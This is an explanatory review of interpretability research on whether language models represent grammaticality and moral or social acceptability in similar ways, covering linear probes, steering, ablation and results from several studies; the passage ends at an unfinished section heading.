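# Do language models encode moral and social acceptability the way they encode grammaticality?

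## What acceptability means and how it is looked for inside a model

Acceptability is how well a sentence or an action meets a norm, and a sentence can meet one norm while breaking another. "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" is grammatical but describes a grave wrong, while "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" is ungrammatical but describes a kindness. Both examples come from *Value Entanglement*, for which Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences that vary independently in grammar and morality. They asked two separate groups of native speakers to rate the sentences from −10 to +10. The medication sentence averaged 8.21 for grammar and −8.14 for morality, and the kidney sentence averaged −7.00 and 8.66.

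A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict text. While it processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers, from which researchers can tell whether the sentence is grammatical and whether the action it describes is rude or wrong. The question is whether the wrongdoing in the medication sentence leaves the same sort of trace in these numbers as the mistakes in the kidney sentence, and whether the model uses both traces. This matters for AI safety because anyone who wants a model to act well would like to check what values it has acquired. Cho and colleagues argue that aligning models with human values depends on such measurements. A trace of wrongness is harder to interpret than a trace of bad grammar, because it might reflect what most people think, what the writer of the text thinks, or how the model itself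 tends to act.

### Grammaticality, appropriateness and morality

Grammaticality is conformity to the rules of a language, and linguists have traditionally treated it as all or nothing. It differs from likelihood, as Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Hardly anyone would have had reason to say it, but English speakers still recognise it as well formed, unlike the same words in reverse order.

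The difference matters for language models because they learn by predicting text. An obvious way to test a model's grammar is to see which of two sentences gets the higher *string probability*, the probability that the model gives to a whole sentence as text. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain how this can mislead. In their account the probability of a string s depends on the message m that someone wants to convey and on whether the speaker puts it into words without error (g = 1) or with one (g = 0):

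P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all m and g

A grammatical sentence can get a low probability because its message is unusual. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", probably because people mostly write about one moon. The remedy is to compare a *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in one small respect, one acceptable and one not. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" have the same message, so a difference in their probabilities is better evidence about grammar.

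A sentence's acceptability is how natural it sounds to a speaker, which is different from whether it is grammatical. Speakers' ratings depend on well-formedness, plausibility, memory load and familiarity. Many listeners accept the doubled preposition in Paul McCartney's "this ever-changing world in which we live in", although the rules of English exclude it. Ratings also come in degrees. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, an article in *Cognitive Science*, treats this as a serious problem for any grammar that sorts sentences into just two classes.

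*Normative acceptability* is whether an action meets a moral or social norm. Its social part, *social appropriateness*, is whether an action fits the manners and conventions of its setting. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans, who judged 37 behaviours in 15 situations on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Ratings depended a good deal on the situation. Reading, for example, had a mean rating of 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes such standards as socially constructed and changing over time, and argues that people follow them with little concentration, much as they follow a habit.

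*Moral acceptability* is whether people judge an action right or wrong. In the classic distinction drawn by the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, people see moral transgressions as more serious than breaches of convention, as wrong in other places too, and as wrong even when an authority permits them. For example, a teacher can let pupils call her by her first name, but few people think she can make it all right for one pupil to hit another.

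Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, built test pairs around this contrast. The two versions of each moral pair differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. Etiquette pairs differ in manners and convention, and other pairs differ in prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators, who did not know which category a pair belonged to, rated how far each difference was a moral matter on a scale from 0 to 3. The mean was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms. This gap is slightly inflated because Liga and colleagues kept only pairs for which at least four annotators identified the intended class of standard, although 227 of 242 pairs passed. Psychologists still dispute whether morality is a separate domain or one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct.

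Grammar, manners and morality are worth comparing because each has norms, recognisable violations and human judgments that come in degrees. Researchers can also build minimal pairs for each, such as "emerges" against "emerge", or comforting a crying child against mocking one. But a grammatical error is in the sentence itself and is made by the writer, while a theft is in the event the sentence reports, which the writer may condemn, applaud or just mention.

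Norms also differ in whom they apply to. Rules of grammar apply to speakers of a language or dialect, and manners apply within a culture and a setting, but people commonly hold others to their moral standards across such borders. Strimling and colleagues treat each rating as one person's estimate of a shared norm, not as a personal preference. That seems right for belching in an elevator but less right for eating meat, because a person may know what most people think and still reject it.

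Whether people agree more about grammar than about morality depends on the cases. For everyday behaviour, about 40 people rated each scenario and the median standard error was 0.32, which implies that individual answers typically had a standard deviation of about two points. In *Value Entanglement*, the raters of the kidney sentences agreed more closely about the morality of the act than about the grammar. Moral disagreement is more common in harder cases, such as stealing medicine for a dying child.

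### Reading a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the *hidden state*. Researchers also call it the *residual stream*, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Each layer's output comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and from blocks of neurons, which transform the information at a single token. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

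In a model with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a hidden state has several thousand entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space, and a hidden state's score is how far it lies along that vector. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. To build one, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model and stores a hidden state for each, often the one at the last token. The researcher then fits the weights on some of the sentences and tests them on the rest.

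The *difference-of-means direction* needs no fitting beyond two averages:

d = mean(acceptable) − mean(unacceptable)

score of x = d · x

Here x is the hidden state of a new sentence, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Li and Kim (2026) use this probe for grammar in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Cho and colleagues compute separate directions for moral, grammatical and economic good, each from 48 contrasting pairs.

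Suppose, for illustration, that hidden states had only two entries. Two acceptable sentences lie at (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two unacceptable ones lie at (1, 2) and (1, 4), with a mean of (1, 3). Then

d = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1)

The acceptable sentences score 8 and 12, and the unacceptable ones score 1 and −1. The point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 2.5), scores 5, so 5 is a natural boundary. The probe classes a new sentence at (4, 3) as acceptable because it scores 3·4 − 1·3 = 9, and one at (2, 4) as unacceptable because it scores 2. Subtracting the average hidden state from every point first moves the boundary to zero, so the sign of the score is enough to classify a sentence.

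### Why reading is not enough

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about a property, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, gives several reasons. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may not use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A flexible enough probe can also reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

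A probe can detect a property almost perfectly even when adding the probe's direction to the model's hidden state has little effect on its answers. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at eight stages of training. Given one example with the property of interest and one without, probes ranked the pair correctly at least 99% of the time, even at the earliest stage. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, adding the probe's direction affected the answer no more than one would expect from a random direction. The tasks did not concern acceptability, and Xun tried only the simplest edit, at one layer, so other edits might have worked.

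To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene while it runs. One such intervention, *steering*, adds a direction to the hidden state. In the toy example, adding d to the sentence at (2, 4) moves it to (5, 3) and raises its score from 2 to 12. If steering a real model makes it rate the action in a sentence as more acceptable, the direction has some influence on the rating.

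*Ablation* removes a direction or a component, to see what the model loses. To remove d, one subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

x − (d · x / d · d) d

The sentence at (4, 3) moves to (1.3, 3.9), and its score falls to 0. Every other sentence's score also falls to 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish between them. Cho and colleagues also subtract twice this amount, which would turn the score of 9 into −9.

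*Activation patching* copies a component's output from a model's run on one prompt into its run on a slightly different prompt. Liga and colleagues use prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". They run the model on both prompts of a minimal pair, copy the output of a single attention head from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every head shows which heads affect the answer.

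Interventions can also mislead. If the answer stays the same after an ablation, the model may still have used the ablated information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. A steering direction may shift several properties at once, so Barez and colleagues count successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of how the model reaches its answer. Control tasks help test whether an intervention affects only the intended property. When Cho and colleagues ablate a direction for morality, they also check the model's ratings of animal sizes, which should not change.

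### Five tests of "encoded the same way"

"Encoded the same way" has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, grammar and morality would each have their own direction, with similar properties. In the strict sense, a single direction or set of attention heads would serve both, so intervening on one would disturb the other. Either claim needs evidence on five points.

1. A simple linear probe can read the property from the hidden state. Simplicity matters because a complicated probe may work the property out for itself. The probe should also clearly beat one that a researcher has fitted to shuffled labels; Li and Kim require a margin of at least five percentage points.

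2. The reading survives controls for correlated properties. For grammar these include string probability and plausibility. For conduct, the main suspect is *valence*, meaning how good or bad something is in general, by any standard: a flood is bad, but it breaks no norm. Cue words are another suspect, since a probe or a component may respond to "morally" in the prompt and to little else.

3. The probe generalises across kinds of violation and across languages. If it captures grammaticality as such, a probe that a researcher fits on errors of verb agreement should also detect other errors, and it should have some success in Russian after fitting on English. By the same reasoning, a moral probe that has seen only thefts should recognise a betrayal.

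4. Changing the property in the hidden state changes the judgment. The change should do more than a random one of the same size, and it should leave unrelated answers alone.

5. The reading follows an identifiable norm. In standard English it seldom matters whose grammar a probe has picked up. With conduct it matters a great deal, and the only informative texts are those in which the candidates (common opinion, the writer and the model) disagree.

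The last test requires more terms, including the *author's judgment*, which is what the writer or speaker of the text would call acceptable. A swindler's diary may present selling counterfeit medicine as clever, and a model needs to detect that attitude to predict the next line well.

The *persona* is the character a model writes as. A *base model* has learned only to predict text and can write as the swindler or the judge. An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training to act as an assistant, and by default it writes as a helpful one.

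The *model's policy* is the continuations, choices and refusals that the model itself tends to produce. A *value probe* is a probe whose reading someone takes as evidence of what a model values. Such a probe could track the swindler's attitude very accurately and still not predict whether the model would help sell the medicine.

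## How models encode grammaticality

A common objection to looking for grammar inside a language model is that the model represents only likelihood. It learns to predict text, so it may favour one sentence over another only because people write such sentences more often. Hu and colleagues quote a critic who calls the distinction between likely and grammatical "entirely foreign" to these models. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT chose "are" over "destroys" as the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". "Are" is wrong because the subject, "duck", is singular, but it is a much more common word than "destroys" and agrees with "horses".

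Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a poor test of what it has learned about grammar, because the model also has to understand the question. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer.

The objection is stronger against string probability. People make agreement mistakes too, so the mistakes get into the training data. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should agree with "key", but speakers often make it agree with the plural "cabinets" just before it. They compare this with a grammatical 18-word sentence about a key "so thoroughly rusted" that it no longer fits the keyhole. Hardly anyone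 would have reason to write that, so an accurate model of likelihood should assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence.

Wang and colleagues quote a probability ratio of 146 trillion to one for GPT-2, from an essay by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox. They say it favours the grammatical sentence, but they almost certainly have it backwards. A ratio in that direction would count against their own point, and the grammatical sentence has twice as many words. Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so long sentences are normally far less probable than short ones.

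Grammar does affect probability, but often by much less than this. Futrell (2026) tested GPT-2 on "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", a variant of Chomsky's sentence. GPT-2 gave it a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and gave the same words in reverse about 2⁻⁹³, which makes the grammatical order about eight times as likely. Topic and length can make much larger differences.

### Why string probability works for pairs but not for single sentences

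The account of string probability that Hu and colleagues propose explains when the effect of grammar is visible. With some simplifying assumptions, mainly that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message, their formula reduces to

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here m is the message, ε is the small chance of an error in putting it into words, and A is a correction for the number of possible errors and for other messages that could have produced the same faulty sentence. Hu and colleagues treat A as constant. Both sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so subtracting the second line from the first cancels the message term and leaves only the penalty for the error.

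Suppose that a grammatical error makes a sentence a thousand times less likely. If the grammatical version of a common message has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the ungrammatical version has a probability of 10⁻¹³. For a rare message, the two probabilities might be 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²³. The grammatical sentence is more likely in each pair. But the ungrammatical version of the common message is ten million times as likely as the grammatical version of the rare one, so no single probability cut-off can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

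By the same reasoning, a carelessly chosen pair of sentences can mislead. A model may well give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is a far more common word than "Cordelia". That would not mean that the model had failed to detect the mismatch between "he" and "herself".

Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the account predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated, and the correlation generally weakens as the sentences differ more in meaning. The difference in log-probability within a pair also correlates with the difference in people's acceptability ratings. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B both give the grammatical sentence the higher probability in roughly 80% of English pairs.

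String probability only partly separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when each sentence is scored on its own. A standard measure of this separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, the AUC for string probability never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for sentence length and word frequency. Without such corrections, string probability could never fully separate the two groups, because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and so for any ungrammatical sentence with nonzero probability there are infinitely many grammatical ones with lower probability.

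Critics reply that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison is not judging sentences as people do. Hu and colleagues answer that any accurate model of text would assign overlapping probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. That seems right, so the overlap is not evidence for or against models having grammar.

Models almost always write grammatically, even though a base model writes by sampling words from these same probabilities. A likely reason is that choosing the next word is more like judging a minimal pair. The candidate words all continue the same text, so much of the message is already fixed.

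### A probe for single sentences

If a model has a signal for grammaticality that is separate from likelihood, we should be able to read it from the hidden state of a single sentence. Wang and colleagues looked for this signal without using any human judgments. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from Project Gutenberg, an archive of books, and made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?". The labels are slightly noisy. Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample and judged about 94% of the damaged sentences ungrammatical and about 94% of the originals acceptable.

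The probe is a logistic regression, a linear probe whose output is a probability:

p(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop. The model reads from left to right, so h can reflect the whole sentence. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer of six base models with one to nine billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. For each model they kept the layer that did best on held-out damaged sentences, usually one near the middle.

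They then tried the probes on three collections built by linguists and other researchers. BLiMP has 67,000 minimal pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA has single labeled sentences, such as the unacceptable "Books were sent to each other by the students". SyntaxGym tests particular constructions, with sentences such as "The farmer near the clerks know many people". Few of these errors look like random damage, so a probe that had only learned to detect such damage should have done badly.

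The table gives the range covered by the six models' 95% confidence intervals. String probability here is the average log-probability per token, which does better than the total log-probability.

| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, AUC on single sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

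The probe improves most over string probability on single sentences, where string probability is weak. Even the best model's probe has an AUC of only 0.79 on BLiMP, so it ranks an ungrammatical sentence above a grammatical one about one time in five. SyntaxGym is harder still, and the two methods' intervals overlap on it for OLMo-3-7B.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the hidden state the probe needs. They joined the hidden states of all layers into one long list and fitted a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, until it used only 0.01% of the entries, or about ten, which they call neurons. A new probe trained on only these neurons still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on equally small random selections also picked up some of the signal, so it is spread widely, though a few entries carry a disproportionate share. Wang and colleagues only read the neurons' values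 and never switched them off, so the result does not show that these neurons produce the model's grammatical behavior.

Li and Kim found the signal with a cruder probe in many more models, testing 25 that ranged from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe was the difference-of-means direction in the final layer. In their first experiment, they fitted it on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on each of BLiMP's 67 datasets. The probe succeeded on 13% of the datasets in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, on 94% in Qwen3-14B, and on at least 40% in every other model.

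A probe counts as successful here if it beats shuffled labels by only five points, which is a low bar. In a later experiment with five of the strongest models, the successful English probes classified only about 67% of sentences correctly. Wang and colleagues got better results with a more flexible probe and a free choice of layer. On minimal pairs, Li and Kim's probe scored up to 13 points below string probability in small models and up to 7 points above it in some large ones. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that a simple direction exists than that it is accurate.

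### Whether the probe reads grammar or something that goes with it

Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so a probe might score well by reading probability off the hidden state. That information is available, since Wang and colleagues could predict a sentence's average log-probability from the last hidden state with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68. But the grammar probe's scores had only a modest rank correlation with log-probability, between 0.23 and 0.31 on BLiMP and up to 0.47 on CoLA. Giving the probe the log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance.

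Li and Kim tested this more directly by fitting probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then have misclassified ordinary test sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and it rose in some. Fitting on the opposite selection, where the grammatical sentences were the probable ones, made just as little difference. Probes that had worked before sometimes stopped working, but only in the smallest models.

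Wang and colleagues also applied their probe to pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". String probability did substantially better than the probe on these pairs, whereas the probe had done better on pairs that differ in grammaticality. This suggests that the probe isn't simply better at detecting anything odd, since it should then have done better on both kinds of pair.

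Li and Kim also tested whether probes detect grammaticality or just general oddness. They used sentences that are all implausible because the verb does not suit its subject or object, and made some of them ungrammatical as well. A probe for general oddness should rate all of these sentences equally bad, much as it would rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as bad as its reversal. But probes fitted on plausible sentences lost only about one point of accuracy, on average, when used to separate the grammatical implausible sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

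They then tested 26 datasets in which the contrast has nothing to do with grammar:

- Six contrast events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, taking two of these at a time.
- Nine use people's ratings of grammatical sentences for arousal, valence, imageability, frequency, how much sense they make, how conversational they are, and how far they concern physical things, places or other people's thoughts.
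- Eleven contrast true and false statements, for example about cities, companies, the relative size of numbers and translations from Spanish.

Grammar probes succeeded on 11.2% of these datasets on average, and probes for the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar datasets. By comparison, a probe for one kind of grammatical error succeeded 55.9% of the time on grammar datasets, including new sentences with the same kind of error. Almost all of the overlap between grammar and the other properties came from a few datasets. So the grammar direction partly reflects general acceptability. One of the other properties is valence, which helps the comparison with morality, but none of the 26 datasets is about right and wrong or manners.

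To test whether the probe relied on the shared part, Li and Kim removed it from the grammar direction, using the same subtraction as in ablation but leaving the model unchanged. Removing the average direction of all 26 datasets, or the single one most similar to the grammar direction, hardly affected the results. Removing an average of grammar directions from other datasets left the probe unable to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Grammar directions for different errors therefore have a good deal in common, and most of what they share is not plausibility, truth or any of the other properties on the list.

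The timing of the signal is consistent with this. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes". Li and Kim took 40 BLiMP datasets with the decisive word marked and fitted separate probes just before that word, at the word itself, and at the end of the sentence. All 25 models had a signal at the word and at the end, but none before the word. If the probes had relied on an accidental difference between the two sets of sentences, a signal could have appeared before the decisive word.

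### Generalisation across constructions and languages

A general signal for grammaticality should not depend on the kind of error. For every model, Li and Kim fitted a probe on each of the 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. In Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of the combinations of fitting and test datasets succeeded at the end of the sentence. Excluding tests where both datasets covered the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two points on average. For example, a probe for verb agreement often detected errors with reflexive pronouns too.

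Probes were still more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 6.6% on average at the end of the sentence and 14% at the decisive word. Some of this advantage comes from superficial similarity, since datasets on the same phenomenon have sentences of similar length that share many words. After Li and Kim estimated and removed this effect, the probes still scored well above the shuffled-label level. The more general signal at the end of the sentence suggests that a model first represents a particular violation and then something closer to "this sentence contains an error", although nobody has traced that step.

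The results of Wang and colleagues point the same way, since their probe was trained only on random damage. Probes that they fitted on BLiMP's carefully built errors also detected random damage, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. But probes do not cover all rules equally well. In all six models, the probe did better than string probability on pairs that test which subjects and objects a verb can take, but worse on pairs that test ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in (0.71–0.78 against 0.82–0.89). Li and Kim also found that probes are nearly always better at detecting some contrasts, and probability at detecting others. The two methods seem to detect partly different things, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has not learned a rule.

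Wang and colleagues applied their English probes, without further fitting, to six other languages. The signal was weaker than in English but still present. The table gives AUC scores for the largest and smallest of the four models they tested this way.

| Language | Gemma-2-9B: string probability | Gemma-2-9B: English probe | Llama-3.2-1B: string probability | Llama-3.2-1B: English probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
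| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the English probe beat the model's own string probabilities in every language. In Russian, those probabilities did worse than guessing, so the ungrammatical sentences tended to be more probable. The probe transferred much less well in the small Llama model, where no score outside Swedish reached 0.6. On Dutch minimal pairs, string probability did better than the probe in all four models. Probes that Wang and colleagues fitted on other languages transferred less well than the English ones, perhaps because so much of the training text is in English.

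Li and Kim found that how well grammaticality probes transfer from English to other languages depends heavily on the model. For German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese, they compared probes trained on that language with probes trained on English. In the two Llama models, whose developers deliberately trained them on several languages, the English probes did almost as well. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the English probes had a drastically lower success rate. But probes trained on the other languages still found a usable signal in OLMo-7B, so a model can represent grammaticality in two languages without using the same direction for both.

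### Changing grammar while the model runs

All of this evidence comes from reading hidden states, but a model might have a use for a grammaticality signal. Li and Kim mention other researchers' suggestion that models track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps to predict what comes next. If errors also cluster, as one might expect in a learner's essay or a hasty forum post, then tracking whether the text so far has been careless would help in the same way. Li and Kim do not know whether errors cluster in the training data. They also point out that the data may include grammar lessons and linguistics papers, which discuss grammaticality explicitly.

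The most thorough intervention on grammar concerns tense and aspect, the verb forms that place an event in time and present it as completed or ongoing. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each tense and each aspect in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They based each direction on the average hidden state of sentences with that form, adjusted for how much those sentences vary. The tense and aspect directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical), so it should be possible to change one without changing the other.

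To steer a model toward a form such as the past tense, Klerings and colleagues added the direction for that form to the hidden state at one layer each time the model produced a token. They counted an attempt as effective if a probe found the intended form in the finished text and the text had not broken down into repetition or lost its verb. When the prompt asked for any sentence, tense steering was effective 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen, while aspect steering was effective 66% and 51% of the time. When the task called for a different form, for instance by asking the model to repeat a sentence in its original tense, the rates ranged from 18% to 73%. These are best-case figures, because they searched over layers and steering strengths and reported the most effective setting.

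The steering often changed more than the verb. Given one prompt, Llama described a sunset over the ocean without steering, but wrote a young woman's account of her vegetarian diet when steered towards the present tense. In a repetition task, "He has thought about this" became "He had not thought about anything else", which has the intended past tense but a different meaning. In a small set of examples examined by hand, steering briefly just before the verb worked best, and longer or later steering could change the topic or spoil the text.

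So models use directions for grammatical features when they generate text. But "She drove her car" and "She drives her car" are equally grammatical, so steering from one to the other changes which correct form the model produces. A model could control tense precisely without using any general signal for whether a sentence is correct. Li and Kim also cite studies in which a small number of units account for a model's preference for correct verb agreement. That evidence is closer to grammaticality, but it concerns individual rules rather than the direction that Li and Kim's probes found across many kinds of error.

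Neither Li and Kim nor Wang and colleagues steer or ablate the grammaticality direction itself. Cho and colleagues ablate a grammar direction, but in sentences that also have moral content. A cleaner test would add the direction to the hidden states of ordinary sentences or remove it, then measure whether the model's ratings or its preference within minimal pairs changed. It would also have to check that meaning and topic stayed the same. The outcome is hard to predict because Xun found near-perfect probes whose directions had no more effect than random ones.

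### Grammaticality on the first four tests

Grammaticality passes the test of **linear readability**. Two groups using different probes, different training sentences and largely different models found a linear signal for it well above chance. This result applies mainly to models with about a billion parameters or more. The smallest Pythia model has hardly any signal.

The grammaticality direction mostly passed the controls for correlated properties. Probability, the most serious alternative explanation, cannot account for the results, and plausibility and truth explain little of them. The direction still encodes a small amount of general acceptability. Since the controls did not include moral or social content, the model's representations of ungrammatical sentences and of wrong acts could overlap in ways that these experiments would not have detected.

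**The probes pass the generalisation test within English and partly pass it across languages.** Their transfer between kinds of error is the best evidence that they detect something like grammaticality in general. Transfer between languages is good in some models and poor in others, so it is not a general property of language models.

Researchers can steer the tense a model uses, and they have located units responsible for particular agreement rules. They have not yet shown whether a model uses its general grammaticality signal when it rates a sentence or chooses its next word.

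## How models encode moral acceptability

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) gave the first report of a moral direction in a modern language model, about five years before the grammaticality probes. The model was BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They chose verbs for good, neutral and bad actions, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal", and put each verb into questions such as "Should I lie?". They used a version of BERT that produces one vector per sentence to get a vector for each question, then averaged the vectors for each verb.

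They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This direction, m, accounted for 25.64% of the variance between the verbs. The moral score of any phrase with vector u was its position along m:

score(u) = u · m

Schramowski and colleagues rescaled the scores so that "killing people" got −1. To compare the scores with human opinion, they asked 29 students and 234 people online 117 yes-or-no questions. The scores correlated with the share of "yes" answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group. The scores also depended on more than the verb, since "killing time" got 0.4. The direction ranked the better action higher in 84% of 966 pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person.

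The analysis used no moral labels, but the choice of verbs supplied much the same information. When Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs at random, the main direction accounted for only about 15% of the variance, and its correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. Some scores also conflict with people's judgments, such as 0.8 for "greeting my friend" and 0.1 for "helping old people", which people approved of about equally. The direction may therefore partly measure how pleasant or ordinary an action sounds.

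Schramowski and colleagues also used the score to filter the words GPT-2 was about to write. For prompts that tended to lead to toxic text, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% to 31%. But the filter works on GPT-2's output, so this result does not show that either model uses the direction itself. Later researchers moved to models that generate text. They read the models' hidden states at every layer, divided morality into several parts, and intervened on the hidden states.

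### Moral violations and breaches of convention

Much of this later work relies on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The theory groups care and fairness together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity because they bind people into groups. A rival view is that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm.

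Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five foundations in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from short scenes that psychologists had written, such as a boy on the subway chuckling at an amputee, and used GPT-5 mini to expand each category to about 200. For each foundation and each layer they computed

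v = mean(violations of the foundation) − mean(breaches of social convention)

Both groups of scenes describe bad conduct, so v separates one kind of bad conduct from another rather than wrong from right. The direction for care, for example, separates cruelty from bad manners, and a high score on it might only mean that a text is about suffering.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model and for every foundation, the moral posts scored modestly higher than the comparison posts at the best layer, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The median AUC across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, whereas grammar probes reached 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP's single sentences. The comparison is a little unfair to the moral directions because Reddit posts are messier than BLiMP, but it also favours them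 by using whichever layer gave the largest gap. Yu and colleagues call the comparison posts both "Social Norm" and "non-moral", so it is unclear whether they concern conventions or no norm at all.

No single depth stands out. In Qwen2.5-7B the gap grows steadily towards the last layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the foundations, the moral posts scored below the comparison posts at a third of the layers, and instruction tuning reduced that share to 4%. Instruction tuning widened the gap for care in Llama but narrowed it for all five foundations in Qwen. The base models already had the directions, so they must have learned them from predicting text.

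To see what the moral directions consist of, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In two of the models, the set has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For each moral direction, the researchers took the ten features closest to it at each layer they sampled. The features matched the moral directions most closely near the middle of the network in Llama-3.1-8B and towards both ends in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

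GPT-5.1 then described the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, and human experts checked the descriptions. Several features near the care direction were most active on accounts of atrocities and physical suffering. Some near the authority direction were most active on regulations and job hierarchies, and one near the fairness direction was most active on texts about the quality of scientific studies. These features mostly represent topics, and some have little to do with morality. A feature for atrocities helps a model recognise what a text is about, which is different from judging that atrocities are wrong.

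### One moral detector or several

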